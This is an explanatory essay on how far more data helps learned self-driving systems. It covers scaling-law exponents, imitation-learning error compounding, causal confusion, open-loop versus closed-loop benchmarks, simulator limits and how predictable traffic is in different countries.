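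They also describe the result as an information-theoretic limit, which is too strong. In their task every rare case has one fixed answer, so a program that stored cases in a lookup table would need only one example of each. The squared penalty comes from the training method, which engineers can change. If they show the network a rare case ten times as often, *p* is in effect ten times larger and the noise requirement falls a hundredfold. But they first have to find the case in their recordings, and the network learns less from ten copies of one recording than from ten different recordings.

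Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the post ends by pointing readers to the company's own tool for finding rare failures. The algebra is sound given its assumptions, but the commercial interest could have influenced the choice of those assumptions and the use of a number from research on language models.

### Is the exponent really below 0.1?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that, under the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1. Using 0.1, they calculate that cutting an error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand takes 10²⁰ times as much data. In their companion post, they set a target of one in a million, which takes 10⁴⁰ times as much. If these figures were right, learning rare cases from data alone would be hopeless.

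The original work gives a different exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, then built a larger one, Chinchilla, to test the predictions they drew from them. To the results of the smaller models they fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. It can never fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent for data is 0.28, nearly three times the exponent in the Mobileye post.

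Later fits give an even higher exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit has an exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives an exponent of 0.353 for a different text dataset.

The exponent of just under 0.1 probably comes from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that loss falls with data at an exponent of 0.095. But the paper fitted the whole loss, with no floor. In the Chinchilla formula, increasing a very large model's training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens reduces its total loss by 13 percent, from 2.34 to 2.03, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06. The part above the floor falls by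 nearly half. The same curve can therefore give a tiny exponent for the total loss and a moderate one for the part above the floor, which is the error that more data can remove.

With the published exponents, cutting the removable error a hundredfold takes about 14 million times more data at 0.28, or about 290,000 times more at 0.366. Both figures are far below 10²⁰, but still far beyond what any fleet could collect. Even at the higher exponent, a company that gathered its existing data in one year would need about 290,000 years at the same pace. The practical conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, but the gap is much smaller, and a better training method has a real chance of closing it.

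Even the corrected calculations apply the formula far beyond the range of data that supports it. Hoffmann and colleagues used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, a hundredfold range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the models used to fit it well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power grows.

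The exponent was also supposed to support the theory, because β = 1.25 produces exactly 0.1. An exponent of 0.28 would require a β of about 2.3, which means a much lighter tail, and neither post measures β for driving. Slow progress in language also has possible explanations other than a heavy tail with noisy labels. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponents of small language models from two other properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra word of context helps in guessing the next one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well simplified models with power laws built into the data represent real language models. Testing any of these explanations for driving would require measurements of driving data.

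### Rare cases that share a lesson

In the Mobileye construction, the correct responses to rare cases can be random and independent of one another. Learning one case then doesn't help the network with the next, so it has to learn each one separately. The correct responses to real road hazards, however, are related. A mattress, a deer and a fallen motorcyclist look different, but all three require the car to brake or steer around something in its lane. A network that has learned this from mattresses and deer may respond correctly to a fallen motorcyclist without having seen one.

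Because the data needed to outweigh the noise grows with the square of a hazard's rarity, learning something that applies to many hazards is very valuable. If the same thing can be learned from a hundred hazards, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of encountering an example is one in ten thousand. The data needed then falls by a factor of 100², or 10,000.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that more data can help a network handle situations missing from its training. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, the researchers sorted recorded drives into 23 scenario types and left two out of training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 demonstrations of the other types did worse on the two missing types than on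 similar ones it had seen. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap shrank sharply, and the network did better on the highway type than on some types in its training set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had learned high-speed driving and low-speed swerving separately and could combine them.

That is directly relevant to freeways, but it covers only two scenario types, both made up of common elements. The test also scored the network's planned paths against recordings without letting the network drive.

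What a network learns from one driver can carry over to another too. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo's researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on predicting the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of the car's own driving. This could help with rare events such as skids, because a test car will pass many skidding cars over the years, even though it may never skid itself. However, the observations all came from Waymo's vehicles, so the observed traffic resembled the traffic around the car whose movements the networks had to predict.

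Applying what was learned in one situation to another can cause errors when the two look alike but require different behaviour. A network that has learned from millions of miles to overtake slow vehicles will tend to try to overtake a patrol car running a traffic break. The shared-structure argument therefore weakens the claim that every rare case needs a large amount of its own data, especially for hazards that call for an ordinary response, but it is much weaker when the rare case is an exception to a common rule.

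### What measured driving data shows

Researchers usually measure the effect of more driving data in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the network's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect the situations it encounters next.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how the amount of training data affects a purely learned driving system. They trained a deliberately simple end-to-end network on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 hours to 8,192. The network received a front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre, and planned the following three seconds. Training and test drives came from different places. About 36 percent of the data was from motorways.

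The error at the end of the planned path fell with an exponent of about 0.4, much faster than the Mobileye figure. But it was approaching a lower limit, and by 8,192 hours of data it had nearly reached it. Doubling the data from 4,096 hours reduced the error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 percent. These projections are probably optimistic, since an earlier version of the fit predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

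Some of that floor may be harmless. If one driver moves over early and another late, no single planned path can match both, even though either may be safe. The network's small size also caused some of the floor. A version with a larger image-processing part matched the small network's best result with around 3,000 hours of driving data, and for lane changes it needed only 1,815.

Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data and lane changes 3 percent, and the small network improved more slowly on lane changes. This fits the rarity argument, although lane changes are also harder to plan. Lane changes are hardly rare, though, so the study gives no evidence about a manoeuvre that appears once in a million examples.

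Its closed-loop result is more worrying. In two simulated highway scenarios with hardly any traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Neither varied training images nor a larger planning component helped. Planned paths kept getting closer to human ones, but the driving did not improve. One likely cause, covered in the next section, is that small errors carry a car into positions missing from its training data.

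Zheng and colleagues trained on more data, up to 4 million demonstrations from more than 30,000 hours of driving. Their network also used lidar and learned to predict maps and the motion of other vehicles alongside the plan, so it had more structure than NVIDIA's. Open-loop error fell with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times the data cut it by about 35 percent. Their fit did not include an error floor, so this exponent is not directly comparable with NVIDIA's.

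In closed-loop tests on 100 scenarios reconstructed from real drives, efficiency and navigation improved steadily as the number of demonstrations grew. Safety improved quickly at first, but the improvement slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly.

Their most useful experiment for rare events kept the total at 2 million demonstrations and changed only the mix of scenarios. Increasing the demonstrations of one poorly handled scenario type, joining a main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569 cut its path error by 22.8 percent. For another type, an increase from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 32.9 percent. If the first type had followed the general law, the same improvement would have required about 6 million extra randomly chosen demonstrations, rather than fewer than 2,000 deliberately chosen ones.

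This agrees with the main practical lesson of the signal-to-noise argument, that increasing a rare case's share of the data works far better than increasing the total amount of data. But a type that appears 643 times in 2 million is still much more common than a fallen motorcyclist, and someone had already defined it and knew how to search for it. The gains were also measured open-loop, so they don't show that the car would have merged more safely.

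Baniodeh and colleagues had far more data, 447,000 hours driven by Waymo's human safety drivers, and trained 84 networks of different sizes. The networks received the positions of vehicles and people, the shape of the road and the state of traffic lights rather than camera images, so the study concerns the learned prediction and planning part of a hybrid system. The researchers varied computing power, network size and data together, so the study does not isolate the effect of data alone. They found that the best use of ten times more computing power was to make the network about four times larger and the dataset nearly three times larger.

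As computing power grew, the prediction error fell along a power law towards a floor. Unlike the other two studies, this one found that closed-loop failures in simulation followed a similar curve. The difference may come from the larger networks, or from giving the planner a clean list of objects instead of simulated images to interpret. This study is the best published evidence that scale can improve actual driving behaviour as well as reduce prediction error.

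A simulated run counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, or caused a collision. The published curve does not separate slow runs from crashes. Baniodeh and colleagues picked varied and interesting scenes for this test, but they don't report results by type of scene, so a fall in total failures could hide a rare scenario that every network gets wrong. They also acknowledge that driving straight dominates their training data, and that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop failures.

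In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden weakness inside the networks. They trained imitation models on increasing numbers of scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and closed-loop performance levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the networks' internal numbers where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. If it succeeded, the network had that information available for planning.

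With more data, the networks' internal forecasts improved most for easy cases, such as vehicles going straight, and much less for vehicles that were turning or reversing. The networks also got better at ignoring distant traffic. But in near-collisions, information about the vehicle that mattered often emerged too late to be useful. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a mistaken forecast inside a network, the plan it was forming usually shifted to a safer path. The network could often plan around a danger once it had the position right, but the extra scenes had not taught it to recognize in time which vehicle was about to cause a crash.

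## Why do small errors grow when a car learns by imitation?

NVIDIA's test network learned to drive from recordings of people, and in simulation it kept leaving the road. People usually stay near the middle of their lane and correct a drift early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre towards the shoulder. When a network trained to imitate them steers slightly wrong, the car ends up in a position the data barely covers. The network's next decision is then likely to be worse and to take the car further out.

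A driving network's decisions largely determine what its cameras record next. Errors don't grow this way in a network that labels photographs, because mistaking a cat for a dog has no effect on the next photograph.

The faster a car moves, the less time it has to correct an error. A car in a standard US lane has about 0.9 metres of free space on each side. If it points one degree off course, it crosses that space in about six seconds at 18 miles an hour and in less than two at 65.

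### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell put a ceiling on the damage in 2010. Suppose a model makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert reached. A drive consists of *T* decisions, and each bad one costs at most 1. Then, apart from a constant factor,

extra cost of imitation ≤ *T*²ε

*T* appears twice because the car can make its first mistake at any of *T* decisions, and once that mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, it may get all the remaining decisions wrong, up to *T* of them.

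At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600. If the error rate is 0.00001, the chance of a mistake in that minute is about 600 × 0.00001 = 0.006. If the car recovers at once, the expected cost is 0.006 bad decisions. If it never recovers, up to 600 bad decisions follow, and the ceiling is 0.006 × 600 = 3.6. (The first mistake comes halfway through on average, so the true worst case is nearer 1.8.)

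A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model first learns from ordinary recordings. Then it drives, and an expert says what they would have done at each point it reaches. These answers are added to the training data, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. The data now includes the half-metre drift and how to correct it.

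DAgger's ceiling is roughly μ*T*ε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the model itself reaches. μ is the most harm that one wrong decision can do, measured in bad decisions, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the ceiling is 0.006 if μ is 1 and 0.12 if μ is 20. If even the expert cannot recover, μ can be as large as *T*, and the ceiling returns to 3.6. The guarantee is therefore strong for a car drifting in its lane but weak for one already sliding towards a barrier. DAgger is also awkward to use on a freeway because it requires letting a partly trained car make mistakes there.

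Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between plain imitation and methods such as DAgger is smaller than theorists had thought. The older analysis bounds the error at each decision, whereas they bound the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point in a drive. A departure can add at most *T* to the total error, so the total grows with *T* rather than *T*².

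Their result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. It also requires a single network that handles every step and can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, but a human driver may overtake a slow truck one time and stay behind it the next. For an expert who varies, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, unless mistakes are recoverable in a similar sense. They also accept that instability in plain imitation probably does occur in practice, for reasons that existing theory describes too coarsely.

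The ceiling is a worst case, and a recent experiment with plain imitation came out far below it. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network makes 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour. It drove for hours without a collision or any help, including on routes absent from its training, and sometimes found its way back after leaving the road. Even in the recorded situations, its steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. It could not have driven for hours if small errors regularly led to disaster, so nearly all of them must have been recoverable.

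But the car was alone on the road. Its training drives had a target speed of 18 miles an hour, and the simulator gave it exact lane positions. Kieto acknowledges that he observed these drives without logging them as a benchmark. His result is good evidence that a car trained by imitation can stay in its lane, but it doesn't show how the car would handle traffic.

### Learning the wrong cause

A model can learn to copy the driver's last action as a shortcut, just as it can learn to follow the car in front. Suppose a driver brakes for four seconds before the cones of a lane closure. At ten frames a second, that is 40 frames of braking, and in all but the first, the car was already braking a moment earlier. The rule "do whatever you did a moment ago" is therefore right for 39 frames and wrong for only one. But a car that follows this rule on the road will never start braking.

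*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the classic account of this fault. In its example, a model's input includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the lamp is on, although the lamp is an effect of braking. With the dashboard covered, it would have to rely on the reason for braking, such as a pedestrian in the road. The researchers tested the idea in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. Models trained with this extra information tended to play worse.

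A model with the same habit can also score well on real driving data. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a simple network received only the car's own speed and acceleration. It matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, without seeing the road. This kind of test would therefore not expose a model that ignored its cameras, though the result doesn't prove that models with cameras do so. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) proposes a benchmark for this fault and combines imitation with reinforcement learning as a baseline.

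Misleading cues can also enter a dataset by accident. While Kieto collected his recordings, the simulator drew the route on the road as coloured points, and the camera filmed them. His network may have learned to follow the points. Removing the points and letting the network drive again would test this, which he lists as future work.

More recordings of the same kind do not fix this fault, because the misleading cue is just as reliable in them. The model has to encounter situations in which the cue and the real cause do not occur together, and it produces many of these itself when it drives.

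### Do good test scores mean good driving?

Most research on end-to-end driving reports open-loop scores, which are easy to compute and repeatable. Wang and colleagues compared the oldest of these scores, path error, with closed-loop results for seven published models on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle gets 60 out of 100.

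UniAD, an established end-to-end model, had the smallest path error of the seven models, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the seven pairs they list give only about −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with smaller errors always scored higher. With only seven models, neither value differs reliably from zero, but the comparison can't exclude a moderate relationship either.

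Newer open-loop tests do better. NAVSIM checks a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, using a formula that includes safety:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the Bench2Drive driving score. This is the best evidence that open-loop testing can be useful, but the sample is small and its numbers come from different papers. Progress predicted the driving score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), partly because nearly all the models already avoided collisions in NAVSIM and partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. A high correlation with the driving score therefore does not imply a high correlation with safety.

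Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested a larger sample of 82 models, though all were variants of one design. The models drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two open-loop measures recommended in earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors in situations where the model's output was uncertain, which they detected by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the output changed. This raised the correlation to 0.69, which still accounts for only about half of the variation in driving scores. They also found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well in their tests than in its original setting, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 0.90.

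Path error fails as a measure of safety mainly because it ignores direction. An error of half a metre is harmless towards an empty shoulder but may not be towards a truck. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare planned paths with an expert's in 151 unusual scenes. The planner closest to the expert, with an average error of 2.44, added some threat in 65 percent of scenes, compared with 51 percent for the planner furthest away, whose average error was 2.62. The study's broad definition of a threat includes merely poor driving. For threats of collision alone, the figures were 17 percent for the closest planner and 9 percent for the furthest.

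### What happens when the models have to drive

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let published models drive for eight seconds at a time in 421 difficult scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Some models of this kind come close to human drivers on open-loop tests, but none did in the closed-loop simulation. The right-hand column shows the results after they added a correction while the model was driving, without retraining it.

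| Driver | Closed-loop score | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 91.1 | – |
| openpilot (driver assistance software from comma.ai) | 64.8 | – |
| RAP | 52.1 | 80.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| DrivoR | 42.8 | – |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 61.5 |

Not all of the shortfall comes from compounding errors. RAP, DrivoR and both versions of DiffusionDrive learned from real camera images, but the simulator renders its own. Zhao and colleagues trained a converter that makes the network's internal representation of a simulated scene resemble that of a real one. It recovered much of the loss in perception, but the models still drove poorly. Open-loop scores became less informative as a simulated drive ran past the models' planning horizon, which is what one would expect if errors accumulate.

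The correction combines the converter with a scorer that compares the model's candidate plans and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. Its gains look very large, but the scorer uses nearly the same safety formula as the test. It also assumes an accurate map and good estimates of how other vehicles are moving, while a real car would have to choose with worse information. RAP's score for comfort relative to its recent motion also fell from 92.8 to 46.2. The experiment suggests that these networks often propose a usable path and then choose another.

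### Teaching a car to recover

The easiest remedy is to put mistakes into the training data. Engineers shift or rotate recorded camera images to look as though the car had drifted, then label them with the steering that would bring it back. They can also disturb the expert's driving during recording and keep the corrections. Kieto started each recording up to 25 centimetres and three degrees off the ideal position, though he did so to vary the routes. His network later recovered from much larger deviations, but he did not train a version without the offsets, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Varied training images had not helped NVIDIA's network stay on the road.

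This method covers only the errors that engineers think of. It works much better for lane keeping, where the errors are easy to list, than for merging at a lane closure, where a late decision also changes what the truck alongside does. It also does little to stop the car from mistaking a cue that accompanies an action for its cause, unless the altered data breaks the link between the cue and the action.

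Closed-loop training, of which DAgger is one form, instead lets the model make its own errors, usually in a simulator. No human can label millions of simulated moments, so developers often replace the human expert with a program that has access to the simulator's exact state. *SimScale* (2026) describes a system that generates new scenes this way and uses such programs or a reward to train the model.

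Reinforcement learning needs no expert to imitate. The model drives in simulation and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a higher reward. In principle this addresses both faults, because a car that drifts is penalised for the consequences, and a car that brakes only when it is already braking hits the queue ahead and loses the reward.

Published results for reinforcement learning are less impressive than the principle. On the Bench2Drive leaderboard, Raw2Drive, trained by reinforcement learning, scores 74.4, and Hydra-NeXt, trained open-loop, scores 73.9. Their designs differ, so the half-point gap is weak evidence about the training method. The highest score in the compilation by Wang and colleagues is 89.2, for SparseDriveV2, which also completed 70 percent of its routes without an offence. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous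 Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that SparseDriveV2 gets its strongest results by ranking candidate paths purely by their resemblance to the expert's. Imitation clearly remains competitive, at least on short simulated routes.

Reinforcement learning can also make driving worse if the reward comes from an open-loop test. DiffusionDriveV2 adds such training to DiffusionDrive. It scored higher than DiffusionDrive in NAVSIM but 13.5 points lower in closed-loop testing. The reward came from scoring each plan against a recording, where the car's errors had no consequences. The training therefore left out the problem it was supposed to fix, which is that one error leads to others.

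Aghajanzadeh and colleagues take a different route, which keeps recorded data but stops imitating speed. Their network still copies the expert's path. It then rates a set of possible speeds along that path for the risk of collision and for the ability to stop at lights and stop signs. For a stop, the training label depends on the deceleration the car would need:

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

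A car travelling at 29 metres per second, 150 metres from a stop line, would need to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared to stop there, which is firm but feasible. The method raised UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive by 28.5 points and that of VAD, a similar model, by 32.7, though it slightly lowered the score of a newer and stronger model. These are the largest gains from a change in training among the results here, and they come from human-written criteria. The collision labels leave out stationary objects such as construction barriers because the imitated path is supposed to avoid them already, so the car would still depend largely on imitation at a line of cones.

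### The limits of practising in a simulator

Any method that trains in simulation also learns the simulator's mistakes, some of which are visual. *DriveArena* (2024), which presents a simulator that generates its own street scenes, acknowledges that differences in appearance make it hard to transfer simulated training to real roads. Zhao and colleagues found that in DriveArena, lane markings could differ between the front and rear cameras, and junctions could change shape from one moment to the next. In another simulator, models mistook blurred patches around moving cars for obstacles, so a network trained there could learn to brake when it sees such patches.

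Changing simulators is enough to expose such habits. UniAD and VAD, both trained on Bench2Drive, scored only 31.0 and 26.3 in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who attribute the low scores to differences in both how the scenes look and how the traffic behaves.

Traffic behaviour is probably the harder problem for freeways. Some simulators replay recorded vehicles, which follow their original paths whatever the learning car does. Others control vehicles with simple rules for keeping a gap. Changing only the traffic lowered RAP's score by about eight points, from 60.0 among vehicles that followed such a rule to 51.8 among vehicles designed to cause trouble. Sun and colleagues warn that simulated traffic often behaves as though other drivers always yield. A car that practises merging in such traffic can be rewarded for accelerating into a gap that is too small, because the simulated truck brakes.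 It can then do the same on a freeway beside a driver who doesn't brake.

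## How far ahead can disorderly traffic be predicted?

Before merging in front of a truck, a car must predict what the truck will do over the next few seconds. How accurately it can do this depends on what makes the traffic hard to predict, and people use "chaotic" to mean three different things.

In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Long forecasts of such a system fail, even though nothing in it happens by chance, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Traffic can also be unpredictable because drivers make choices their earlier driving gave no sign of, such as taking an exit at the last moment. Visitors call the traffic in Delhi or Taipei chaotic because it is disorderly. Scooters, buses and carts share the road without keeping to lanes, and their drivers use informal rules to decide who goes first. Someone who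 knows those rules may find such traffic fairly easy to predict.

In a mathematically chaotic system, more precise sensors extend the forecast a little. Sensors cannot reveal a decision that a driver has not made yet, so the car has to prepare for several outcomes. Of the three, disorder is the most likely to become easier to predict with more data, provided the data comes from the right place.

### Do small differences grow in traffic?

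Some idealised models of traffic are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Conejero, Murillo Arcila and Seoane-Sepúlveda (2015), in *Linear chaos for the Quick-Thinking-Driver model*, prove chaos for an endless line of cars. *Dynamic analysis in Greenberg's traffic model* (2017) finds chaos by computation when one of the model's parameters exceeds 2.5. Real traffic need not behave like either model.

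Researchers measure the growth of small differences with the Lyapunov exponent, λ:

difference after time *t* ≈ starting difference × e^(λ*t*)

McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, estimated this exponent for ten simulated cars on a circular road 100 metres long. The cars started at 5 metres per second, with random differences of about a millimetre per second. Each followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. The exponent was 0.078 when drivers reacted instantly and 2.86 when they reacted half a second late.

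McClain and Bhadani give no unit for the exponents. If, for illustration, they are per second and a sensor misjudges another car's position by 10 centimetres, an exponent of 0.078 doubles the error about every nine seconds, so it reaches about 15 centimetres after five seconds. With an exponent of 2.86, the error doubles about every quarter of a second and exceeds a metre and a half within one second. The higher figure is hard to believe for real traffic, because the error would double twice before any driver reacted to it.

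A positive exponent does not prove chaos either. The simulated cars settled into a stop-and-go pattern that repeated itself, and chaotic motion never repeats. The simulation shows instability, meaning that the cars cannot stay evenly spaced. When McClain and Bhadani replaced one of the ten cars with an automated one that let its gap vary, the exponent became negative, with or without the delay. An automated car may therefore make the traffic around it easier to predict, although the simulation included only nine other cars, all on a ring.

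Data from real motorways also provide evidence against chaos. Siegel and Belomestnyi (2017), in *Stochasticity of Road Traffic Dynamics*, compared speed records from detectors in the road surface in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, with artificial records that had the same averages and correlations but were otherwise random. Hidden deterministic rules should have made the real records behave differently in their tests, but they found no sign of such rules on time scales shorter than a day. They accept that nobody can formally prove that such rules are absent. A detector also records each car only once, so the result applies more to the flow of traffic than to the path of a single car.

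Experiments with lines of cars suggest that much of the unpredictability comes from the people driving. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) describes 25 cars following one another on a road in Hefei, China. The gap behind a car kept changing considerably even when that car held a nearly constant speed, and the swings in speed grew towards the back of the line. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) attributes the growth of small swings mainly to random factors.

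Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, tried to reproduce a similar experiment using one cause at a time. With instability alone, the swings grew at an increasing rate from car to car, whereas the real ones grew at a decreasing rate. They conclude that instability still dominates the waves on freeways, while random driver behaviour dominates at city speeds. Instability can therefore determine whether a slowdown on a freeway becomes a jam some minutes later. Predicting what a merging car will do involves a much shorter horizon, over which random driver behaviour probably matters more.

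A rough calculation supports this. Treiber and Kesting put the typical strength of random acceleration, *Q*, at about 0.2 m²/s³. If the driver never corrected for it, the spread in the car's position after *t* seconds would be

spread = √(*Qt*³ ÷ 3)

That gives a spread of 0.3 metres after one second, 1.3 after three, 2.9 after five and 5.8 after eight. These figures are on the high side because real drivers correct, but the five-second spread is nearly twenty times the 15 centimetres calculated from the slower exponent. The estimate also covers only small variations in speed, whereas a driver who changes lanes ends up a whole lane away.

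### How a learned forecast handles choices

A truck approaching an exit may leave the freeway or stay on it. A network trained to output a single path with the smallest average error would tend to predict a path between the two, through the barrier that separates them. Modern predictors therefore output several paths, typically six, and give each a probability.

MTR, a widely used predictor, uses a map and the recent movements of all nearby road users. It starts from typical end points, called anchors, which come from grouping the paths in the training data. The network refines these into full paths and estimates how likely each one is. If drivers in the training data never made a manoeuvre, no anchor will lie near its end point.

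Public tests usually look only a few seconds ahead, for instance five or six seconds in *RetroMotion* (2025). That paper gives a common score, in which lower is better:

score = distance from the true end point to the closest predicted one + (1 − *p*)²

Here *p* is the probability the predictor assigned to that closest path. The second term is at most 1, so a score well above 1 is mostly distance, in metres.

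A rare intention should get a low probability, which can stay low even after the driver starts to show signs of it. Suppose that one car in 1,000 in the next lane will cut in during the next few seconds. Without other evidence, the correct forecast for any one car is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that half of the drivers who are about to cut in first drift towards the line, while only one in a hundred of the rest do. If a car drifts, the probability that it will cut in rises to about 5 percent. A good predictor would still rate the cut-in as unlikely, although a careful driver would already be easing off.

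The cut-in's low probability is harmful if the planner prepares only for the most likely future instead of weighing that probability against the severity of a crash. It is also harmful if the predictor leaves the cut-in out of its six paths altogether, and the usual score would hardly reveal this. Missing by about one lane width (3.7 metres) once in 1,000 cases adds less than half a centimetre to the average error.

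### Forecasts in unfamiliar traffic

A study in Taiwan provides one of the clearest measurements of how well a predictor works on traffic it was not trained on. In *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed six busy locations from drones, and 70 percent of the road users they tracked were pedestrians, cyclists or riders of scooters and motorcycles. They then trained a separate version of the predictor MTR on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. The datasets were HetroD, the Chinese drone dataset SinD, and two recorded from cars.

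| MTR trained on | Score on Waymo data | Score on SinD | Score on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo data (US) | 2.28 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| nuScenes (US and Singapore) | 10.43 | 5.14 | 6.76 |
| SinD (China) | 26.34 | 2.06 | 3.30 |
| HetroD (Taiwan) | 26.49 | 3.71 | 0.44 |

The version trained on Waymo's data did about three times worse on the Taiwanese data than on Waymo's own. Taiwanese traffic doesn't explain all of this, because the version trained on nuScenes did even worse on Waymo's data than on HetroD, though cars recorded both nuScenes and the Waymo set, largely in American cities. Chen and colleagues think the drone's viewpoint explains much of the gap, since a drone sees every road user all the time while a car loses sight of many. That would explain why the SinD version did well in Taiwan, but so would the many two-wheelers and pedestrians that SinD shares with HetroD.

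The local score of 0.44 also overstates the network's accuracy, because it was tested at the same locations where it was trained. At locations it had not seen, its score worsened to 1.17. Training on six junctions was not enough for the network to predict driving throughout Taiwan.

Even so, the results for two-wheelers suggest that much of the apparent chaos is riders following local customs the model hasn't learned. The Waymo-trained version scored 8.69 on two-wheelers, compared with 3.64 on cars and other larger vehicles. Training on local data improved those scores to 1.16 and 0.83. Local recordings could not have helped this much if riders were choosing their paths at random, though part of the gain must again come from the familiar viewpoint and junctions.

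It is harder to say whether the same holds for India. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between 24 datasets, none of them from India, in all 552 possible directions. They found that the similarity between two datasets, as measured by a trained network, was a good guide to how well a predictor would transfer between them. A developer could use this measure to choose training data for a new country.

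Many recordings of Indian traffic are now available. For *Beyond Lanes* (2026), drones filmed 550 metres of a six-lane road in Chennai for 36 minutes, during which traffic ranged from free flow to stop-and-go waves. Ali's *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (2025) provides open data from six sites around Delhi. *FactorJEPA* (2026) introduces about 1,000 hours of footage from 22 cities, including auto-rickshaws, street vendors and animals. These datasets record how other road users move, so a trial of an automated car on the same streets would be much stronger evidence of whether one can cope there.

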